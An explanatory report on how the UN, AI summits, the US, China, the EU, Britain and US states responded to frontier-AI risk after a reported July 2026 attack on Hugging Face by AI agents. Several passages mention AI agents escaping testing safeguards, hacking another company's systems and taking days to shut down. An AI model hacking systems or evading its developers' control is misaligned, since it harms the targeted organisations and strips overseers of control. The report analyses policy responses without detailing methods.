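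A government that receives a warning has to decide whether to believe it, because a state could launch an attack and call it an accident. Harack and colleagues don't think states can yet verify agreements to detect and respond to emergencies in computer systems, but say this might be possible after five years of effort. Until then, a warning will be most credible if it includes details that the receiving government can check itself, such as the addresses of the computers involved.

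## How have governments responded at the United Nations and in diplomacy?

Governments have set up international bodies to study and discuss AI, but none that can inspect an AI company or order it to stop. In September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, 22 political leaders called for work towards a body that could set standards and make verification possible. The United States and China, where companies build almost all the leading models, did not join that call but agreed to talk to each other.

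### Seven recommendations and what became of them

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed 39 experts to a High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, was published on 19 September 2024 and contained seven recommendations. Three days later, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement on technology policy that covers most of the same subjects.

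| Recommendation | What governments or the UN did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International scientific panel | The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. | Adopted |
| Policy dialogue, twice a year | The Assembly created a yearly Global Dialogue, which first met in July 2026. | Adopted, with fewer meetings |
| AI standards exchange | The Compact encouraged standards bodies to cooperate, and three of them opened a shared database in 2025. | Changed |
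| Capacity development network, linking training centres | The Compact promised partnerships for training rather than a network. | Changed |
| Global fund for AI | The Compact asked for ways to raise voluntary money. Guterres proposed a fund in 2025, but no state has to pay into it. | Left to donors |
| Global AI data framework | States set up a working group on data governance in general. | Changed |
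| AI office in the UN Secretariat | The technology envoy's office became the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in 2025, with a remit wider than AI. | Changed |

Minkara describes the UN Scientific Panel as a direct result of the advisory body's recommendation. The body's final report can't have had much influence on the Compact, because diplomats had been negotiating the text for months and finished within days of the report's publication. The body's interim report of December 2023 had more time to affect the negotiations.

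Governments adopted the least demanding ideas most fully. The Panel and the Dialogue don't require any state to change its laws, and the Panel can't compel a company to hand over evidence. Ideas that needed steady funding did worse, and funding is now a problem for the Dialogue too. In November 2026 Zambia complained that nobody had secured the money poorer countries would need to participate meaningfully in the Dialogue's second session.

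The advisory body did not recommend an international agency for AI. It thought that states might need one, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. The lack of a global regulator in 2025 was therefore consistent with its advice. Whether the July attack met the body's condition for an agency is a matter of judgement, but the attack led some leaders to reconsider whether to create one.

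### How the Panel lost the support of the United States

In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote. The United States led the first, on safe and trustworthy systems. China led the second, on helping developing countries gain access to AI, and about 140 countries backed it, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). Assembly resolutions generally can't bind states, but they can create UN bodies and assign them tasks.

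Resolution 79/325, which set up the Panel and the Dialogue, also passed without a vote, on 26 August 2025. According to a United Nations press release, the Dialogue aims to strengthen AI governance, support the UN's development goals and narrow the digital divide. Many delegations cared at least as much about a fair share of AI's benefits as about control over its most advanced forms.

The Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The United States objected to a UN role in governing AI, though the Panel includes two American experts, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, as well as two experts from China. According to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, Ukraine abstained because it objected to one member, the Russian expert Andrei Neznamov. We can't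 infer from either country's position whether its government thinks advanced AI can be controlled.

The Global Dialogue received the Panel's preliminary report in July, but it can't make rules. Its next session is due in May 2027, ten months after the attack on Hugging Face, so governments that wanted to respond sooner had to do so elsewhere.

### Two proposals that went further

In May 2025 a group of experts led by the futurist Jerome Glenn delivered a report on artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly. The Council is an association of former Assembly presidents and has no power to act on what it receives. The group, which included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, wanted the Assembly to hold a special session on AGI. They proposed an observatory to give early warning, a certification system, a UN convention and a study of whether to create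 an agency.

Resolution 79/325, adopted three months later, provided for none of these. The Panel does part of the observatory's job by publishing risk assessments, but it has no equipment or legal right to monitor systems as companies develop them. The focus on general AI may also have been too narrow, since the July agents broke into another company without being able to do every kind of human work.

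A second group of campaigners asked for bans. Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN Panel, presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the Assembly in September 2025. The text warns that meaningful human control over AI will become increasingly difficult in the coming years. Its supporters wanted governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to enforce them.

More than 200 prominent people signed the call. According to the campaign's press release, they included OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* notes that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had not endorsed it, although both had earlier backed a statement that reducing the risks of AI should be a global priority. The call's signatories wanted binding rules that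 would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, while the earlier statement included no specific request to governments.

With weeks left before the deadline, governments have not agreed on a list of red lines. A year after the launch, two of the organisers, CeSIA and The Future Society, joined AI Safety Connect in a narrower appeal. Their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges countries to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A single limit may be easier to negotiate than a list, but this one would be hard to define. METR found that AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, so a rule would have to distinguish tools that help researchers from systems that replace them.

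### The September call for control

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement during the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and exploited security weaknesses.

Press reports disagree about how many countries signed. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counts 22 leaders, including Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, which leaves 21 countries. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also gives 21. Reports of "22 countries" seem to count the Commission as a country. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the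 United Arab Emirates. Besides the United States and China, the countries that did not sign include Britain, France, Japan and India, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*.

The leaders called for AI companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to work towards common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds.

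The third request relies on a trigger instead of a forecast. But the statement doesn't specify any thresholds or who would measure them, and crossing one would lead only to a meeting. The statement isn't binding and doesn't ask for a slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports.

Stubb and Støre, who wrote the appeal, differ on where to take it next. Stubb told Politico, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, that he would prefer a body within the UN like the International Atomic Energy Agency. But he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of its link to the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and the G20, under Britain's coming presidency, would take it up because these smaller groups of large economies are more focused. The G20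 has the clear advantage of including both the United States and China.

Guterres welcomed the call and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to work with the Panel (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026). Campaigners were less satisfied. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre welcomed calls for coordination but said the urgency required practical solutions (*Statement*, 2026). Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, thinks politicians are losing control of companies, not of a technology. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could already enforce existing laws against hacking and threaten executives with prison.

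Spielkamp is right that prosecutors could act sooner, without waiting for a treaty. But his plan relies on the governments with jurisdiction over the companies, so it gives the people of Kenya or Singapore no say if those governments choose not to act. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also blamed the Hugging Face incident on the company's management, according to Lianhe Zaobao, and used this to support Donald Trump's idea of appointing an official to oversee AI in the United States.

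The Panel's brief on the attack came out on the same day as the leaders' statement, so it can't have prompted the statement. The leaders may have drawn on the Panel's July report, but they cited the incidents and warnings from scientists and company executives as their reasons. This suggests that one real attack influenced these governments more than a scientific assessment had.

### A resolution with the Panel's name on it

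In November, the General Assembly's Second Committee, where all UN members discuss economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution about the Panel and the Dialogue by 79 votes to 57. The draft's title refers to support for the functioning of both bodies. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

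So far only the committee has approved the resolution, although Vedomosti's headline reports that the General Assembly adopted it. The Assembly's plenary is due to consider it in December.

Sources disagree on the number of abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, gives 47, while Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) and other Russian outlets give 42. The higher figure is more likely because it brings the number of participating states to 183, the same as in a vote on sand and dust storms that EconoTimes reports from the same meeting, whereas 42 would bring it to 178. However, EconoTimes also gives 47 for a trade resolution and could have copied the number by mistake. The difference doesn't affect the outcome, because the UN counts only votes for and against.

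The 57 governments' explanations focused on the draft's text and the process behind it, and don't show that they opposed the Panel or denied that AI is hard to control. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Britain pointed to the lack of consensus. The United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches.

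Several of these governments had asked for more international oversight two months earlier. Norway helped launch the September call and later voted against the Russian draft. Canada, Australia and Ireland had also signed the call. China and India voted for the draft but hadn't signed the call. A government's position on this resolution therefore doesn't reliably show whether it wants outside checks on frontier models.

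The draft's content helps explain why. Its 13 points affirm the UN's central role in discussing non-military AI and the need to protect human rights throughout a system's life. According to Vedomosti, the draft also warns against a few companies and states monopolising AI and calls for wider access for developing countries. A state can support all of this and still oppose inspections or limits on training. 72news.ru reports that Russia itself sees no need for further restrictions on military AI and that the UN has postponed its discussion of AI weapons until 2028.

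Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy representative at the UN, called the opponents' arguments tricks to delay important decisions. The Russian state outlet Sputnik presents the vote as a contest with the West in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). Some of the draft's supporters saw the vote differently. Mexico, for example, voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. This request matters because the Panel's findings will persuade fewer governments if they come to see the Panel as one side's project.

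### The AI summits

Outside the UN, governments have met at a series of AI summits, which first focused on the risks of advanced AI and later expanded to many other subjects.

| Summit | What governments signed | Who signed | Who declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A declaration on the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No leading AI power |
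| Seoul, May 2024 | A ministers' statement on safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A declaration on AI's benefits, with voluntary initiatives | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | No leading AI power |

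The Bletchley Declaration recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. It committed its signatories to cooperate on understanding those risks.

The most specific promises came from companies at the Seoul summit. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. The promises were voluntary, and each company would set its own levels.

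In Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign for different reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. As in the November vote at the UN, one government objected because it wanted less regulation, and another partly because the text avoided hard questions.

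The United States and China both signed again in New Delhi, but the declaration committed them to very little. Over the four summits, the number of signatories roughly tripled while the commitments on dangerous AI became vaguer, so the number of signatures is weak evidence that governments agree about controlling AI.

### The Security Council, Washington and Beijing

The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose binding obligations on all member states. Any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto a decision.

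The Associated Press reported that the Council discussed AI in September 2026 and that Altman and Amodei were among those who briefed it. The Russian technology outlet CNews reported in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) that the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI and "shifting responsibility to international organisations". China called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing position would help some major powers preserve their technological lead through monopoly.

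Each government's position serves its own interests. Trump told the Assembly that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else and meant to stay there. A country in the lead has more to lose from common limits, while a country that is behind gains if they slow the leader down. This doesn't prove that either government was insincere, but China's speech is weaker evidence of sincerity than a commitment that required it to give something up. China could have signed the September call, which asks for independent testing and verification, but it hadn't when the list of signatories came out.

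The Council discussed computer attacks again in November. Frederick Humphries, a Microsoft executive, told members that the median time between the discovery of a security weakness and a working attack was now under 24 hours, EconoTimes reported. The Council takes longer than that to negotiate a resolution, even when its members agree.

The United States and China have made more progress in direct talks. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a political statement without verification, but it is the closest the two governments have come to a shared red line.

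On 20 September 2026 senior American and Chinese officials promised further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times. After Trump met Xi later that week, the American government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune. The two sides planned to hold their next exchange by November.

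An incident channel can carry only what officials know. If it had existed in July, U.S. officials would have had nothing to report for about a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, because OpenAI hadn't yet discovered that its agents were responsible. The channel also gives neither country a way to check what the other's companies are training, which is the information both governments most need if AI development is a trust dilemma.

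## Have governments changed their own laws, and did the recommendations cause it?

The European Union has binding rules for frontier models and an office that can fine companies for breaking them. California and New York have passed narrower laws, while the US federal government and Britain still rely mainly on voluntary arrangements. Some of these measures resemble what scientific and UN bodies had recommended, but there is little evidence that the recommendations caused them.

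| | Is loss of control named as a risk? | Must outsiders test models? | Must companies report incidents? | Can an authority halt a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Yes, if a company follows the voluntary code, with exceptions | Yes, within 2 to 15 days under the code | The Commission can request its withdrawal from the market |
| US federal government | Not in any frontier AI law | Only under a voluntary accord | No duty specific to frontier AI | No specific power |
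| California | Yes | No | Yes, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | Yes | No | Yes, within 72 hours | No |
| Britain | Only in policy papers | No | No duty specific to frontier AI | No specific power |
| China | In official guidance | Many public chatbots need a security assessment | Yes, for serious cybersecurity incidents in general | Regulators can suspend a public service |

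### The European Union

The AI Act's duties for the most capable models are brief, so a code of practice from July 2025 explains how companies can meet them. The code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that companies following the code must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

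The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an unofficial copy of the relevant part of the code, defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Companies that sign must also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk category than any they have built. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, which seems wise given the poor record of AI forecasts.

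Outside evaluators must test a model unless it is no riskier than one the company has already assessed, or the company can't find qualified evaluators after an early search. A public call open for 20 business days would count as such a search. A company that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The countdown starts when the company learns its model was involved, so in July it would have started only after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

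Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, said in November that companies had reported incidents but sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, and that her officials had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). On 6 November the Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe.

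The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The European Commission may also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the official text of the Act on the Commission's site (*Article 93*).

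Most of the July agents ran on an unreleased model, and a company can't withdraw a model it hasn't released. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach. The Act exempts some research, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who say the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The same people expect the Commission to open formal proceedings in December or January. So far, the Commission has confirmed only that it requested information.

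The EU has also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products to August 2028. These rules include a requirement that people be able to oversee a high-risk system and interrupt it, for example with a stop button. The EU gave companies more time to provide this control method, one of the simplest, while the UN Panel was warning that control methods were inadequate.

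### The United States

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that its internal controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing problems. The accord doesn't create a government auditor or a common way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore both pass audits that examined different things.

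California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. They must disclose how much they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The law therefore covers unreleased models to some extent, though it gives the state no power to stop one. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties with a shorter reporting deadline.

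Illinois also has a frontier safety law. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would "federalize" all three states' laws, according to the office of its co-author Lori Trahan, cited in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The bill would require incident reports and independent audits. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike the EU's power of withdrawal, this power would clearly apply to unreleased models.

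Congress has not passed the bill, and Trahan was still rewriting it on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. The two proposals depend on each other, because an official can order a company to stop a model, but the company may not be able to do so quickly. In July, OpenAI took nine days to find and shut down every version of the models involved.

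### Britain and China

Before the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which listed loss of control among the risks of frontier AI and encouraged companies to publish their safety policies. But the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The UK AI Security Institute has some of the best testers in any government, but it depends on companies for access to their models.

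China regulates AI mainly as a service to the public. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register, and they let regulators suspend a service that breaks the rules. The assessments have focused largely on forbidden content. A national AI safety framework revised in 2025 discusses loss of control, but it is only guidance. The 2023 rules exclude systems that a developer doesn't offer to the public, so they wouldn't cover an agent that escaped from an internal test, although China's general cybersecurity law might.

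### How could anyone tell that advice caused a law?

The UN's advisory body published its seven recommendations in September 2024, after the EU had adopted the AI Act, so they can't have caused the Act. The UN Panel's first report came out a year after the EU's code, so it can't have caused the code either.

Timing alone also doesn't show that an incident caused a measure. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) notes that the AI Office's new enforcement team arrived just after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their incidents, but the Act had fixed the starting date two years earlier. Trahan and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. Their draft, published in early June, already required outside audits every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's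 *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

Shared wording is stronger evidence, especially when it includes arbitrary numbers. The June draft applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and defined a catastrophe as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it gave developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. All these numbers are in California's law, and the drafters almost certainly took them from there. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* calls this a familiar pattern, in which states act first and Congress borrows from them.

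General phrases are weaker evidence that the recommendations caused a change. For example, the EU's code refers to the precautionary principle, but that principle has been in the EU's treaties since the 1990s.

Citations in official records can also help show that recommendations influenced a law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. They published their report in June 2025, he signed SB 53 that September, and the law's opening section mentions the group's recommendations. This evidence is much clearer than any linking a UN report to a national law, partly because Newsom both requested the advice and decided whether to sign the bill.

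A simple calculation shows how much each kind of evidence is worth. Suppose that before looking at any evidence, someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a report influenced a law. They then learn that the law came after the report. This had to be true if the report had influence, but suppose it would also be true 60% of the time if it had none. The estimate rises to

0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 42%.

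Suppose they learn instead that the law cites the report, and that laws cite influential reports half the time and others only 5% of the time. The estimate rises to 81%. But politicians also cite experts to defend decisions they have already made. If they cite 25% of reports without influence for this reason, the estimate is 46%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a citation from before a decision is stronger evidence of influence than one in a press release afterwards.

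Lobbying and elections could also explain why governments changed their laws. The tech trade group CCIA estimates that replacing state AI laws with a national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Almost all of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the group assumes. But the industry has lost some important fights. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Connecticut's governor signed an AI law that CCIA had asked him to veto.

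Elections may have mattered more in the latest round. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and on 19 November Trahan said she would change her bill so that stricter state laws could survive. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The poll combined the two subjects, so we can't tell how many of these voters feared losing control of AI and how many didn't want a data centre near their homes. Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that the second group was large.

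### The EU's code: plausible influence

Scientific advice probably influenced the EU's code. The AI Act's 2024 preamble says "international approaches" had drawn attention to problems of control and alignment with human intent. The code uses the same phrase to introduce its four risks. Neither text names a particular report, but by then the Bletchley Declaration and the papers around it had put loss of control on the international agenda.

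In December 2024, seven months before the code, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reported a survey of 76 experts on 27 safety measures. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective, and 62% to 87% said the same of outside audits before release. The code includes both measures. But the AI Act already required companies to report serious incidents, so the survey could have influenced only the details of that duty. It could have had more effect on the rule about outside evaluators, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

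The people who wrote the code are a better clue. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) names Yoshua Bengio, who was leading the International AI Safety Report at the time, among the chairs who drafted the safety chapter. The code's definition of loss of control is very close to the one that the UN Panel, which he co-chairs, used a year later. The similarity more likely comes from some of the same people working on both texts than from the EU influencing the UN.

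This makes it hard to say what the international assessments added. Without them, the Commission might still have appointed Bengio, and the code might have looked much the same. Scientists had influence here, but perhaps more because they took part directly than because governments had read their reports.

When the code came out, its chairs urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, create a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and update the computing threshold so that the strictest rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies. The Commission has since opened a whistleblower channel and, in summer 2026, added 38 people to the AI Office, but the threshold is still 10^25 operations.

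Britain hosted the summit that led to the Safety Report and has had the same evidence as the EU, but it has passed no frontier AI law. The evidence was therefore not enough by itself to produce a law. The EU had been negotiating an AI law since 2021, so scientists already had a draft they could influence.

### The White House accord: an incident explains more

The July incidents explain the American accord better than any recommendation does. The companies agreed to ensure their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, three of the six signatories, had disclosed that their models had done this.

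The accord would almost certainly have been the same without the UN Panel's brief on the attack. The brief came out only eight days before the signing, and the American government opposes a UN role in governing AI. Without the attack itself, though, the accord would have been much less likely to include a specific promise about hacking.

A new model's abilities had already prompted some rethinking before any agent broke into Hugging Face. Previews of Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears that attackers could exploit security weaknesses much faster. In May, according to National Law Review, the administration was considering a rule requiring government clearance before some frontier models could be released.

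Politics, rather than the incidents, explains why the accord is voluntary. An incident can put a subject on a government's agenda, but politics determines how much the government does about it. The administration had spent the previous year trying to limit state regulation of AI, and the companies had obvious reasons to prefer making promises to needing a licence. The signing also took place five weeks before an election in which AI was a major issue.

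The accord's structure probably has a source older than the EU's code. Both texts divide work in a similar way between managers, an internal oversight team, outside auditors and a board committee. This similarity doesn't show that Washington copied the EU, because banks and other large companies have organised risk management in much the same way for decades, and both texts may have drawn on that practice.

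### Ozone and climate

In *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), Ronald Mitchell and co-authors argue that a scientific assessment influences policy when its audience sees it as salient (relevant to a decision the audience has to make), credible (scientifically sound) and legitimate (produced by a process that treats the audience's interests fairly). Governments can differ on whether the same report meets these conditions.

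The agreements to protect the ozone layer are the usual example of success. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone. States signed a framework convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists announced the discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, followed in 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. States agreed to review the limits regularly against new science, and by 1990 they had replaced the planned 50% cut with a complete phase-out.

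Science clearly helped, but so did other factors. The ozone hole alarmed the public, a few companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to be able to sell substitutes.

Climate scientists have had a harder time influencing governments. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed a climate convention two years later. The evidence has become much stronger since then, yet global carbon dioxide emissions are well above their 1990 level, so a lack of credibility can't be the main obstacle. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and replacing them affected almost every industry and voter.

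AI resembles the ozone problem in that a few companies make the most advanced products. It resembles climate change in how much money is involved, and the companies have no safer substitute for frontier AI to sell instead. A general warning about advanced AI may therefore fare as climate science has, while a specific, inexpensive safeguard, such as a separate login for every agent, has better prospects.

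The UN Panel faces a trade-off between two of Mitchell's conditions, legitimacy and relevance. It avoids making recommendations in order to keep its legitimacy, but this may make its reports less relevant to ministers drafting laws. The Montreal Protocol handled this by building scientific reviews into the treaty, so that each new assessment reached governments when they were due to reconsider the rules. The chairs of the EU's code asked for a similar review about every two years.

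### Do companies keep their commitments?

In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well their public disclosures matched the voluntary promises they had made to the White House in 2023. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclose about their practices, so a company could guard its model weights very well, publish nothing about it and get a zero. The events of the following July also happened despite OpenAI's high score.

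Legal duties haven't guaranteed compliance either. In late August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the EU AI Act. Some went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data or joined informal talks about compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Calculating a compliance rate would require knowing how many companies the duty covers.

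Neither result shows whether the rules changed anyone's behaviour. To find out, researchers would have to compare companies that made a commitment with similar ones that didn't, both before and after the commitment. Meta refused to sign the EU's code, so such a comparison is possible in principle. But there are so few frontier developers that a change of leadership at one company could outweigh any effect of the code, and companies that sign may have been more careful in the first place.

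Incident reports could mislead in a similar way. If companies report more incidents next year, their agents may have become harder to control, or the companies may have become better at noticing incidents.
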